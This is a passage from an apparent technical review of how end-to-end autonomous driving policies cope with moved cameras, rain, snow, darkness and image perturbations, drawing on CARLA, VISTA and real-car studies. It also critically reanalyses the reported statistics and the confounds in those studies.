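TCP's driving score equals its route completion in every row but one, so in those rows it incurred no penalties. Its score collapsed because it covered less than 5 percent of the distance at −10 degrees and never set off with the camera lowered. ST-P3 finished every route from every camera position but committed more infractions. With the original cameras, its average penalty multiplier was 0.44, about what a policy gets for hitting one car and running one red light on each route. At −10 degrees the multiplier was 0.24, roughly what it would get for also hitting a second car.

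TCP drove almost normally with the camera a metre higher, but hesitated and failed completely with it 0.7 metres lower. Misjudged distance is a poor explanation for this. Under the fixed-row rule, a lower camera makes everything look farther away, so the policy should drive too boldly, while a higher camera makes everything look closer, so it should hesitate.

A more mundane possibility is that the car's body blocked the camera's view. CARLA lets users place a camera anywhere, even inside the vehicle. If TCP's camera sits above the roof, lowering it by 0.7 metres could leave it facing bodywork, and tilting it down could bring the roof or bonnet into the picture. Raising it or moving it forward would leave the road in view. This would fit the four results, provided that −10 degrees means downward, as it does in CARLA's convention. This is a conjecture, but a single frame from the lowered camera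 would be enough to check it. If it is right, the score of 0.00 reflects a blocked view and is weak evidence of sensitivity to height itself.

Starting every route with the car at rest may also make the scores more extreme. In recordings of expert driving, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later. A policy that has learned this pattern may stay stopped unless the image contains a familiar cue to start. A moderately unfamiliar image can then produce a score near zero, while a slightly more familiar one produces a score near 90.

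Small differences in this table are unreliable. The viewpoint-robust planner from the same paper scored 14 points higher with the camera raised a metre than in its original position, which suggests that scores from so few routes vary widely by chance. By that standard, TCP's 4-point drop in the raised position is too small to count as an effect, and the baseline's 7-point drop at +5 degrees could also be chance. TCP's 22-point drop at +5 degrees is harder to dismiss.

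The baseline gives the fairest estimate of how much driving suffers, because its developers trained it for this test on a known camera position. It lost between 28 and 41 points under the four larger displacements but still completed most of its routes. After the forward shift, its multiplier fell to about 0.36, the same penalty as hitting two cars per route. This shift was the most harmful change, as it was for most planners in the recorded scenes.

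### Separating an unfamiliar view from a worse one

Lowering the camera gives the policy an unfamiliar view, and the car in front also hides more of the road. Part of the drop in driving performance in these tests may therefore come from missing information, which more training could not recover. Separating the two effects requires testing two policies at the lower position, one trained there and one trained only at the original position.

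In *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024) compared four sensor configurations for TransFuser in CARLA: near the rear-view mirror, above it, at the centre of the roof, and at a very high baseline position that they call impractical. CARLA's traffic does not repeat exactly between runs, so they recorded the data for all four configurations in a single run, which let each policy learn from the same traffic seen from a different position.

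Even when the sensors were in the same position for training and testing, the two positions around the mirror gave better driving scores than the roof centre or the very high baseline, so a higher view is not automatically better. When the position changed between training and testing, every performance measure fell. Training on a mix of positions recovered much, but not all, of the loss in the infraction score, the part of the driving score that reflects collisions and traffic violations. Stelzer and colleagues do not report the same gain for the other measures.

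The lidar moved together with the cameras in all four configurations. A lidar in a new place hits different surfaces and casts different shadows in the top-down scan that TransFuser uses, which could cause some or even most of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that a mismatch in sensor position harms a policy that would drive well with the sensors in either position if trained for it, but it can't show how much of the harm comes through the camera images.

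### A moved sensor on a real car

The best measurements from a real car also concern lidar. Tampuu and colleagues trained their lidar-based rally networks with the sensor at the centre of the roof, but someone moved it to the front before their last session. They tried to compensate by changing which part of the surround image the networks received, but the networks still drove much worse. The table shows the average distance each of three networks drove before the safety driver had to intervene.

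| Lidar network | Original position, autumn | Original position, snow | Moved forward, spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,221 m | 425 m | 436 m |
| Second | 4,233 m | 364 m | 481 m |
| Third | 2,811 m | 226 m | 252 m |

Moving the sensor reduced driving performance about as much as snow cover did. The season also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sensor position, but season alone is unlikely to explain the tenfold drop. The spring conditions were close to those in the training data, and three camera networks drove between 1,199 and 4,232 metres per intervention in the same session.

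These drives also suggest that a small change in average error can hide much worse driving. With the lidar moved, the three networks' mean distance from the human driver's path grew by only 2 to 5 centimetres, while interventions became nine to eleven times as frequent. The average stayed low because the safety driver cut off the worst deviations, and because a car can follow the right path for kilometres before one bad turn. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), which altered camera images on a real car without moving the camera, reports a similar problem. The altered images often caused abrupt steering changes, so even a small average error could make the driving unstable. If planners behave the same way, an extra 0.1 metres of L2 error in a recorded scene could be harmless or hide a few dangerous moments.

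The closest evidence on a truly small change comes from shifting the image crop sideways by one pixel, which biased the driving of these networks. Tampuu and colleagues explain that a crop from further left should make the car steer further right, and that the effect can accumulate as the car drives. Under the simple steering law, the shift would move the car 18 centimetres sideways if the network steered by a point 30 metres ahead. A passenger could plausibly notice that, so even a network that isn't unusually fragile could show this bias. The car's trouble with certain turns is harder to explain this way.

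The sideways shift corresponds to a small error in yaw, and the vertical shift of a few pixels corresponds most closely to an error in pitch. If the rows cover about the same angle as the columns, the vertical shift is roughly one degree, and a loaded or braking car can pitch by that much. But the group had not planned a test of crop position, and people who know that an input has changed may see effects that are not there, so their impressions are mainly a reason to run a proper experiment.

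### Changes of one degree or a few centimetres

No published study appears to have moved a driving policy's camera in steps of a degree or two, or of a few centimetres, and recorded how the driving changes.

The results for large displacements allow a rough guess at the effect of small height changes. Under the fixed-row rule, the distance error is nearly proportional to a small change in height. If L2 error behaved the same way, DiffusionDrive's extra 0.89 metres for a one-metre rise would shrink to about 4 centimetres for a 5-centimetre rise. For pitch, if the loss never shrinks as the tilt grows, the loss at +5 degrees is an upper limit for a one-degree tilt in the same direction. That limit is 0.10 metres of L2 error for the three planners that Cho and colleagues tested on recorded scenes. The limit for TCP, 22 points of driving score, is too loose to be useful. These estimates don't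 cover a mounting that changes without anyone updating the extrinsics.

Several studies do cover wrong extrinsics, by leaving the images alone and adding errors to the numbers that describe the camera. For a system that uses those numbers to place pixels in space, this creates the same disagreement between image and numbers as an unnoticed movement would. None of the studies concerns driving itself:

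| Study | Task | Errors in the supplied values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MapLightning* | drawing road maps | a range of rotations and translations | accuracy 26.7 → 12.8 (rotation) and 7.5 (translation) at the largest errors |
| *NCGR* | detecting objects in 3D | up to 3°, 6°, 9°, 12° or 15° per axis | smallest step is already large for a car |
| *VersaCamVLA* | robot arm | 2° and 20 mm; 5° and 50 mm | success 52.6% → 52.1%; 50.4% |

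The accuracy figures from *MapLightning* (2026) are for an existing method that relies on extrinsics, tested on nuScenes. The paper's own method does not use extrinsics, and the images had not changed, so its accuracy necessarily stayed the same. This result is no evidence that the method would remain accurate if the camera really moved.

The smallest rotations tested in *NCGR* (2026) are about twice the 1.4 degrees measured in the suspension example. Only *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tests errors near the range of real mounting deviations, and typical errors of 2 degrees and 20 millimetres per axis lower its success rate by only about half a percentage point. But its policy is designed to work with different camera arrangements, and it controls a robot arm, which sees its target from close by. An error of 2 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object half a metre away by less than 2 centimetres,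 but at 30 metres, a more relevant distance for driving, the shift is about a metre.

Testing a planner on a different vehicle usually doesn't isolate the effect of moving the camera. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) takes planners trained on nuScenes and tests them on 465 recordings from a German research car, whose cameras have a similar layout but slightly different extrinsics and intrinsics. The roads, traffic and car also differ, so a change in the scores could not be traced to the cameras.

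### Vision-language-action models

Much of the newest work uses vision-language-action models, which build a driving policy on a network pretrained on large amounts of images and text. Because those images come from many different cameras, the policy might depend less on how its own camera is mounted.

The 2026 robustness tests mostly degrade the images without moving the camera. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applies eight image disturbances, including two strengths of random noise, to Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters. *GWMDriveVLA* blurs, darkens, compresses or adds noise to the images. No published test appears to move the cameras of such a driving model by a small, known amount.

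*AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of vision-language-action models for robot arms fell from over 90 percent to below 30 percent when the camera was moved. It attributes the drop to the models working directly on 2D images without information about the camera's position, which makes them overfit to the views in their training data. Pretraining on varied images evidently did not prevent this overfitting. The explanation also applies to driving models of the same design, but the percentages do not, because grasping an object and following a lane tolerate very different errors.

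The closest test on driving models changes the whole camera rig. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026) evaluates models on vehicles whose camera arrangements were absent from training. An additional training task that teaches the model a top-down view of the scene improved planning on these vehicles when the training data covered few arrangements, but it helped less as the data covered more. This suggests that, even after large-scale pretraining, a model trained on few rigs lacks spatial information that it would have learned from a more varied set. The number of cameras, their lenses and their positions can all differ between vehicles, so the test does not isolate the effect of height or pitch.

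## How much simulated driving suffers in rain, snow and darkness

Weather and darkness mostly change how things look in the image, and sometimes hide them, whereas moving the camera changes where they appear. More varied training can help a policy handle images that look unfamiliar, but it can't show the policy a lane marking that is covered by snow. Most measurements come from simulators, and the early ones covered only fairly mild weather.

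### What weather and darkness do to an image

Fog mixes the light from an object with light that the fog itself scatters towards the camera. An object of brightness $J$ at distance $d$ appears with brightness

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. The contrast between a white line and the asphalt shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, which by the usual definition leaves 5 percent of the contrast at that distance, a lane marking keeps 74 percent of its contrast at 10 metres, 41 percent at 30 metres and 17 percent at 60. The horizon disappears altogether.

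Dry asphalt scatters light in every direction, but a film of rainwater acts partly as a mirror, so a wet road looks darker in some places and has bright streaks under lamps and headlights in others. It also reflects the car ahead upside down below its tyres, which blurs the line where the car meets the road and makes the car's distance harder to judge.

When snow covers road markings and kerbs, human drivers rely instead on tyre tracks, roadside poles and the cars ahead. An imitation policy would need recordings of snowy roads to learn to do the same.

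At night the camera collects too little light. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average, the count varies randomly by about $\sqrt N$, so a hundredth of the light makes the noise ten times larger relative to the signal. Headlights light the road just ahead of the car and leave most of the rest dark, apart from lamps and reflectors. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the image, because a car at 15 metres per second moves half a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

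Researchers can imitate some of this by editing daytime photographs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, replace each brightness value $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

$$f'=\operatorname{clip}\big[\,k\,(\operatorname{sat}_s f)^{\gamma}\,\tau+\sigma\varepsilon\,\big]$$

The edit cuts the colour saturation to 45 percent ($s$), raises the result to the power $\gamma=2.2$, multiplies it by $k=0.45$, tints it blue ($\tau$), adds random noise $\varepsilon$ of size $\sigma=7/255$, or about 0.027, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Ignoring the tint, white drops from 1 to 0.45, a mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.10 and a dark grey from 0.2 to 0.013, which is about half the size of the noise. Yang and colleagues call the edit "night-style" because it applies the same rule to every pixel and so adds no pools of headlight or lit street lamps.

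### Grip is a separate problem

A wet or snowy road also changes how the car moves. The shortest distance in which a car can stop from speed $v$ is

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road. With typical values of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for packed snow, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 14 metres on asphalt and 57 on snow. A policy that sees a snowy road perfectly must still brake earlier and take bends more slowly, and behaviour cloning can teach it that only if the expert did so.

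The CARLA tests hardly address how weather affects grip. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the simulator's weather as changes in sun, sky light, cloud, fog, precipitation and puddles, and do not mention grip. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) collected training data with an automated expert that drives at 35 kilometres per hour on straights and about 15 in turns. Its rules make no allowance for rain, so a policy that copied it perfectly would drive through a downpour as if the road were dry, and would lose no points for it. The scores measure how well a policy sees in bad weather. On a real road, bad weather affects vision and grip together, as it may have done when the lidar networks of Tampuu and colleagues drove so badly on snow.

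### The early CARLA results

Results from 2017 suggested that new weather was a minor problem. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 14 hours of driving in one CARLA town, in four kinds of weather, and tested it in two other kinds. On the hardest task, reaching a destination among cars and pedestrians, it succeeded in 83 percent of episodes in the training weather, 82 percent in the new weather and 38 percent in a new town. The group attributed this to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. They had also artificially varied the brightness, contrast, saturation, blur and noise of the training images, which imitates some of the effects of weather.

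An episode in that test counted as a success even if the car hit something. In the new weather, the policy drove only 1.9 kilometres between collisions with other cars, compared with 3.3 in the training weather, but it hit pedestrians less often.

Codevilla and colleagues closed this gap in 2019 with the NoCrash benchmark, where any collision above a set force ends the episode as a failure. The choice of weathers stayed much the same:

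| Test | Weathers in training | Weathers held out |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | clear day; clear sunset; daytime rain; daytime after rain | cloudy day; soft rain at sunset |
| NoCrash, 2019 | clear noon; clear sunset; heavy rain at noon; noon after rain | sunset after rain; soft rain at sunset |

The NoCrash policy had already seen sunset light, falling rain and wet roads, so the held-out weathers only combined them in a new way. Codevilla and colleagues call the new weathers of the original CARLA test "derivatives" of the training ones, and the description fits their own benchmark as well. Their policy, CILRS, is a convolutional network that receives one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. After training on 10 hours of driving, it had these success rates:

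| Traffic | Training town, training weather | Training town, new weather | New town, training weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

In the training town, the policy did at most 6 points worse in new weather than in its training weather. In the new town, with empty streets, it did 24 points better in new weather. The simplest explanation is that the two held-out weathers were easier for it than the average of the four it had trained on. If so, the small loss in the training town is poor evidence that the policy would cope with weather unlike any it had trained on.

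The same network trained on 100 hours of driving showed the opposite pattern. In the new town's empty streets, its success rate fell from 72 percent in the training weather to 55 percent in the new weather, where 42 percent of episodes ran out of time. In the training town, it still succeeded in 99 percent of episodes in the new weather. Ten times as much driving in the same four weathers evidently did not make the policy robust. Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained on more data more often stopped and never set off again. They also estimated that success in dense traffic can vary by up to 42 percent with the random start of training, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

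One of the older methods in the paper's comparison, however, lost at least 20 points in new weather on empty streets, although the tables are inconsistent about which method it was.

A larger failure came from a fault in the graphics. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) used the NoCrash weathers in a newer version of CARLA. In dense traffic in the training town, its baseline policy fell from 88 percent in the training weathers to 29 percent in the held-out ones. The simulator had drawn some reflections in puddles as black patches, which appeared only in the held-out weathers, and the policy often took them for obstacles and stopped. The result is little guide to performance in real rain, but it shows that one unfamiliar pattern on the road can badly impair a policy that otherwise handles changes of weather.

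Their best policy lost only 4 points, from 86 to 82 percent, despite the black patches. It had learned from a coach, a network trained by trial and error that receives a top-down map of the traffic instead of camera images. The map looks the same in sun and rain. The camera policy was trained to match the coach's internal features as well as its actions, which pushed it to produce the same features in any weather. Even this policy's steering oscillated when sun glare hid the lane markings.

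None of these weather conditions includes snow, thick fog or night. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) later tested a CILRS policy in CARLA in heavy fog and night glare, with and without thermal information added to the image. The policy drove more safely with the thermal information in both conditions and both towns. Nobody had retrained the policy, so this information must have restored something the policy had already learned to use.

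### Changing one condition at a time

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) is the most detailed study of larger changes. It uses VISTA, a simulator that takes images recorded on real drives and re-renders them from the car's new position as the policy steers. VISTA's rain and darkness should therefore look more realistic than CARLA's.

Five factors describe each test: the scene (country or city), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). The main policies learned from dry summer days on country roads with cars, and the tests changed one, two or three of these factors.

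An episode lasts 200 steps at 30 steps per second, which is just under seven seconds. The policy succeeds if nothing makes the simulator stop the episode early. Each test has 100 episodes, so the success rate should be a whole percentage, but many of the results are not, such as 60.6 percent. These results may be averages over several runs, or the average share of the episode that the policy completed, which Mallak and Maalouf also measured. If they are average shares, the true success rates would be lower.

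Seven-second episodes are short enough to make a poor policy look acceptable. If failures come at random, a policy that succeeds in 69 percent of episodes would complete nine in a row, or about a minute of driving, only about 4 percent of the time. A policy that succeeds in 88.5 percent would do so one time in three.

Mallak and Maalouf report these average losses, relative to each policy's success in its own training conditions:

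| Single change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Country to city | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

Snow has no separate result because it was tested only in combination with winter, so two factors changed at once. Snowy winter roads with animals instead of cars reduced performance by about 24.5 percent, less than night alone did.

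The gap between night and rain is probably smaller than it looks. The published results for individual tests include none in which rain was the only change for one of the main policies. The 6.9 percent figure for rain matches the result of a single policy, which scored 93.1 percent in a rainy city. That policy was one of the strongest in the study and had already trained in a dry city. The night figure is an average that includes much weaker policies. A policy with the same design as the one tested in the rainy city, but trained only on the country roads, lost 7.9 points at night. By that comparison, night and moderate rain lower scores by about the same amount.

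It is also unclear how much of driving the tests cover. The main text describes policies that output steering and throttle, but the appendix gives only path curvature as the training target. If the appendix is right, the policies learned little besides steering, which would help explain why replacing cars with animals hardly mattered.

### Which networks coped best

The choice of network mattered more than most changes in conditions. All policies in this table trained on 14 recordings of the same summer conditions. The success rates are averages over 15 tests with one to three changes, and some of the times were calculated from ratios in the paper.

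| Network | Mean success under changed conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 49.2% | 17 ms |
| Convolutional network with memory, 16 frames | 47.0% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer on DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Vision transformer on CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
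| Vision transformer on BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | about 2,355 ms |

A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to relate. Both succeeded in 100 percent of episodes in their training conditions. After a single change to those conditions, the convolutional network succeeded in 41 percent and the transformer in 63 percent.

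DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large networks that other groups had trained on general image collections, with text as well for CLIP and BLIP-2. Mallak and Maalouf kept these networks frozen, so driving data did not alter them, and trained only a small transformer on their features. This added 27 to 31 points. The image collections presumably include many pictures taken at night, in rain and in snow, so the large networks would already have been trained on these conditions even though the transformer had not.

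BLIP-2's result is the best but of little practical use as it stands, because the model needs about 2.4 seconds per decision. A car at 15 metres per second covers 35 metres in that time. A simulator can pause until the decision is ready, so the delay need not lower the score. DINO scores only 4.5 points lower and runs at nearly VISTA's 30 images per second.

Past frames did not help the vision transformer, although in principle they could reveal a marking that glare hides in the current image. The two policies that received 16 frames, covering about a second, succeeded in only 61 and 59 percent of episodes even in their own training conditions. Mallak and Maalouf describe these policies as more resilient to a first change, but their success rates started low and had less room to fall. The experiment shows that simply adding frames can fail, but it does not show whether a policy that uses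 them well would cope better with bad weather.

### Which recordings to train on

According to the abstract, adding recordings, "from 5 to 14 traces", produced a gain of 11.8 points. But the 5 recordings were from spring and the 14 from summer, so the season changed as well as the number. The policy trained on the spring recordings averaged 45.4 percent, and the one trained on the summer recordings averaged 57.2. Five summer recordings gave 52.4 percent, so the gain from adding summer recordings alone is 4.8 points. A policy trained on a single autumn recording reached 51.5 percent, well above the one trained on five from spring.

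The average gain from using 14 summer recordings instead of 5 was small, and the extra recordings from the same conditions seem to have helped mainly when several things changed at once. With one change, 14 recordings did slightly worse than 5, at 63 percent against 65. With two changes they did better, at 56 against 50, and with three the gap grew to 13 points, at 49 against 36.

Mallak and Maalouf also recommend training on snowy winter roads if a car will meet only one change in conditions at a time, because a policy trained this way averaged 98 percent after a single change, compared with 77 percent for spring and 65 percent for summer. However, these averages cover different tests. Only one condition in the published results differs from snowy winter days in a single factor, and it replaces cars with animals. The summer policy's single changes included the two hardest, night and the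 city. Over all tests, the winter policy averaged 50.9 percent and the summer policy 52.4 percent, so there is little evidence that training in snow works better than training in summer conditions.

Mixing conditions in the training data gave clearer results. The policy with BLIP-2 features, trained only on country roads by day, scored 60.6 percent in the city by day and 80.7 percent in the rainy city. When Mallak and Maalouf added country roads at night to the training data, the score in the daytime city rose to 70.1 percent, while the score in the rainy city changed little, to 78.7. When they also added the dry city by day, the score in the rainy city rose to 93.1, so the policy's errors there had apparently been due more to the city than to the rain. The added data did little harm in the original conditions, where success stayed above 98 percent. But night recordings didn't help in every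 night test. On dark country roads with animals, adding them lowered the score from 86.2 to 80.8, a difference that could be chance with 100 episodes.

### What darkness does to a plan

A success rate doesn't show whether a policy drives too timidly or too boldly in the dark. Yang and colleagues examined the paths that six published policies planned in recorded street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. They gave each policy every scene in its original form, with the night-style edit, and with the pedestrian erased.

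Darkening the images shifted every policy's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. On average, erasing the pedestrian shifted the plan only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far. Little of the effect of darkening can be due to lost information, because a separate detector still found the pedestrian in 90 percent of the darkened images.

In darkness, three of the six policies planned to drive faster, whereas a careful human driver slows down at night. Planned speed rose by 37 percent for DiffusionDrive, 16 percent for SimLingo and 12 percent for LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser. Their paths also passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive's plan was still slow, because it normally covers only half the distance that the human driver covered. SimLingo, which trained in CARLA, already planned more than twice the human's distance. Two vision-language-action models,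 AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, changed their speed by 2 percent or less. Only DiffusionDriveV2 slowed down noticeably, by 8 percent. It is also the only one of the six that uses lidar, which darkness does not affect, but one policy is not enough evidence to attribute the slowdown to lidar.

These are open-loop results with an artificial night, so they can't show how often a car would have hit someone. They suggest that a policy can fail in the dark by driving too confidently, which a seven-second steering test would probably miss.

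### Why the losses do not add up

Mallak and Maalouf measured a loss of 28.6 percent in a city at night, less than the 31 percent loss for either change alone. If the two changes caused failures independently, a policy that survived each one 69 percent of the time would survive both 48 percent of the time, a loss of 52 percent. This is lower than the 62 percent obtained by adding the two losses, because an episode can fail only once.

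They suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness removes. This may partly explain the results at night, but the policy with BLIP-2 features also did better in the city when it rained, and rain doesn't restore edges. Since VISTA replays recordings, the dry city, the rainy city and the city at night must come from different drives, quite possibly along different streets. If the dry daytime recordings happened to contain sharper bends, the city would look easier at night and in rain. A fair comparison would need the same streets in each condition.

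Changing from spring to summer and from day to night at once caused a loss of 81 percent, far more than the separate changes suggest. Night alone caused a loss of 31 percent. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the combination, because the two figures describe different policies. The 81 percent must come from a policy trained in spring, and the only one described is the transformer with five spring recordings, the weakest of the three that Mallak and Maalouf compared by season. The 31 percent also includes policies with pretrained features.

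The averages by number of changes are also an unreliable measure of how a policy handles added difficulty, because each covers different tests. The policy with BLIP-2 features scored 89.0 percent after one change (five tests), 87.6 after two (seven tests) and 89.8 after three (three tests). The dry daytime city, its worst condition at 60.6 percent, lowers the average for one change, while snowy winter roads, where it scored about 99, raise only the averages for two and three.

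Camera mounting is not among the five factors, and none of these studies tested bad weather and a moved camera together. Geometrically, poor visibility could either increase or reduce the effect of a tilted camera. Fog hides the horizon, so a policy that uses the horizon to correct for the tilt would lose that correction. Darkness hides the far road, where a tilt causes the largest errors, so a policy steering by the few metres of road in its headlights might be less affected by the tilt than it would be by day.

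## Rain, glare and dirt on real cars, and training against them

Simulated rain and darkened photographs only approximate bad weather, so a policy may react differently to real conditions. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports the most thorough road test. Stefano Lambertenghi, Matthias Weil and Andrea Stocco let a network steer a full-size car while software altered its camera images. They then retrained the network on altered images and tested it with real mud, raindrops and glare.

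### One car on one street

The car was a Volkswagen Passat estate, and the street was public and 450 metres long, with three bends and no junctions. It had no lane markings, and parked cars took up part of the right-hand lane, so the network had to find the gap it could drive through.

The network closely follows NVIDIA's PilotNet and receives a camera image cropped to show mainly the road. It learned by behaviour cloning from 292,000 images, about 2.7 hours of driving, all recorded on this street. During the tests the car travelled at a constant 20 km/h, so the network controlled only the steering.

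The 41 image alterations come from *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a software library that *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) had earlier used with driving simulators. Some imitate weather or dirt, such as frost, raindrops and sun glare. Others add noise, blur the image, change its colours or draw patterns over it. Each can be applied at five levels of intensity.

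Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the alterations at three levels:

- **Recorded data.** They altered the 3,840 images of a 128-second drive and measured how much the steering command changed from the network's own command for the unaltered image.
- **The car's computers.** They replayed recordings on the car's hardware to check that each alteration took less than the 33 milliseconds between images. Five were too slow, including rain and fog, so neither was part of the live tests.
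- **Live driving.** Software altered each camera image before it reached the network. The group began with the strongest version of each alteration and tried weaker ones only after a failure. The published outcomes show one run per strength.

### Which alterations made the car fail

Of the 36 alterations that were fast enough, 15 caused a failure at one or more of the five strengths. In this selection, the offline error is the mean squared change in the steering command, averaged over all five.

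| Alteration | Offline error | Strengths that failed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 2 to 5 | steering too erratic to start |
| False colour | 1.76 | 3 to 5 | collision |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 3 to 5 | turned too little |
| Frost | 1.11 | 2 to 5 | turned too much; collision |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | none | |
| Histogram equalisation (contrast) | 0.65 | none | |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 5 | turned too little |
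| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 3 to 5 | turned too much |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 3 to 5 | turned too much |
| Snow | 0.21 | none | |
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail) | 0.10 | 5 | collision |

The library has two versions of snow. At four of the five strengths, "snowflakes" stopped the car from setting off, while "snow" caused no failure even at full strength. A claim that a policy can or can't handle snow may therefore depend on how the snow was drawn.

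Erratic steering occurred at the start, and most other failures happened around the bends or beside the parked cars after them. In some runs the car turned too little, began to recover, but still drifted into the parked cars.

### How well offline error predicted failure

Across the alterations, the rank correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found no overlap between the two tests' five worst combinations of alteration and strength.

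The lack of overlap overstates the disagreement between the offline test and the driving results. Each combination was run only once, so its failure rate can only be 0 or 100 percent, and more than 30 combinations tie for worst. Any list of the worst five is therefore arbitrary. The four alterations with the largest average offline errors all caused failures from strength 2 or 3 upwards, so the offline test identified the most harmful alterations, but it was unreliable for the rest. For example, raindrops had about three and a half times the offline error of glass blur, yet only glass blur made the car fail.

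A small average can hide a short, large error. The paper equates a steering change of 3.14 with half a turn of the steering wheel, so the commands appear to be in radians. Suppose that an alteration makes the network wrong by half a turn for one second, or 30 images, and has no effect on the rest of the recording. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{30\times 3.14^2}{3840}\approx 0.08$$

This is less than the high-pass filter's 0.10. In that second the car travels 5.6 metres, which is far enough to hit a parked car. Large momentary errors were common, with 17 alterations changing the command by more than half a turn at least once.

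Errors that alternate between left and right can raise the average error as much as errors to one side, but they partly cancel out in the car's path. Histogram equalisation produced the jerkiest steering of any alteration, but the car still completed the route. As in any open-loop test, the recording also can't show how errors build up.

The 2022 rally-road study by Tampuu and colleagues suggests that average steering error could usefully be combined with a measure of how abruptly the commands change from one image to the next. Across 17 combinations of network and driving conditions, average error on recordings had a correlation of −0.76 with the distance driven per intervention. The abruptness measure did about as well, at −0.72. Combining the two gave −0.82, although the improvement could be chance. Smoothness alone is not enough to judge a network, since one that always gave the same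 command would be perfectly smooth.

### Training on altered images

For each training image, Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy, choosing the type and strength of the alteration at random, and kept the original steering command as the target. They fine-tuned the network on the originals and copies together. They then drove both the original and fine-tuned networks along the full street three times per condition.

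| Condition | Original network: runs completed | Distance covered in failed runs | Fine-tuned network: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |

The paper also lists heavy cloud as a condition but gives no results for it. The five conditions in the table account for all 30 runs the paper reports.

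Outside normal conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 of its runs and the original network completed 1 of 12, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The fine-tuned network's true failure rate is much less certain, because its 15 runs total less than 7 kilometres. A network that failed one run in six would still complete 15 in a row about 6 percent of the time.

The experiment also compares only two trained networks. Codevilla and colleagues found that success in simulation can vary widely with the random seed used in training, so another pair might show a smaller gap. The fine-tuned network had also received extra training, and it stayed closer to the reference path even in normal conditions, with an average deviation of 1.02 metres against 1.18 for the other network. Extra training on unaltered images seems unlikely to explain success with a muddy windscreen, but a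 third network trained that way would have tested this.

Every run took place on the street where the training images came from, with the same bends but in a different season and with different parked cars. The results are good evidence that a network can learn to drive a familiar street despite dirt and glare, but they don't show whether the benefit carries over to a new street.

The alterations didn't need to be realistic to help. None of the 41 imitates a wet road, yet the fine-tuned network completed all three runs on one. Performance with artificial raindrops was also a poor predictor of performance with real ones. The original network coped with artificial drops at full strength, on a slightly shorter route, but failed all three runs with real drops. Perhaps the alterations helped because their variety kept the network from relying on details that any one of them could destroy. *Bridging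 Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) found something similar in a perception task, where real images of snow and rain improved performance in fog more than images of fog did.

### Turning clear recordings into bad weather

More realistic methods redraw the scene. Image translation changes the weather in a recorded image or video. A generator can instead draw new images from the scene's labels, such as the road map and vehicle positions. Both methods usually keep the recorded path as the training target, so the road and traffic must stay where they were.

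Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, train a model to change the weather in driving videos. Nobody has recordings of the same drive in both clear and bad weather, so they start with real bad-weather videos and create rough clear versions. The model learns to turn each clear version back into the real video, and later training replaces the rough versions with better ones that the model produces. A further stage rewards the model when the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in its output overlap with those in the input. They calculate this reward with the same weather in the input and output, because rain or snow can hide a marking even when the translation is correct.

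Keeping the recorded path also assumes that the driver would have driven the same way in bad weather. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly, saying that driving should depend mostly on the scene's layout and little on weather or light. This is reasonable for steering around a parked car but not for speed, because a wet road has less grip. The network on the 450-metre street avoided this problem because it controlled only the steering.

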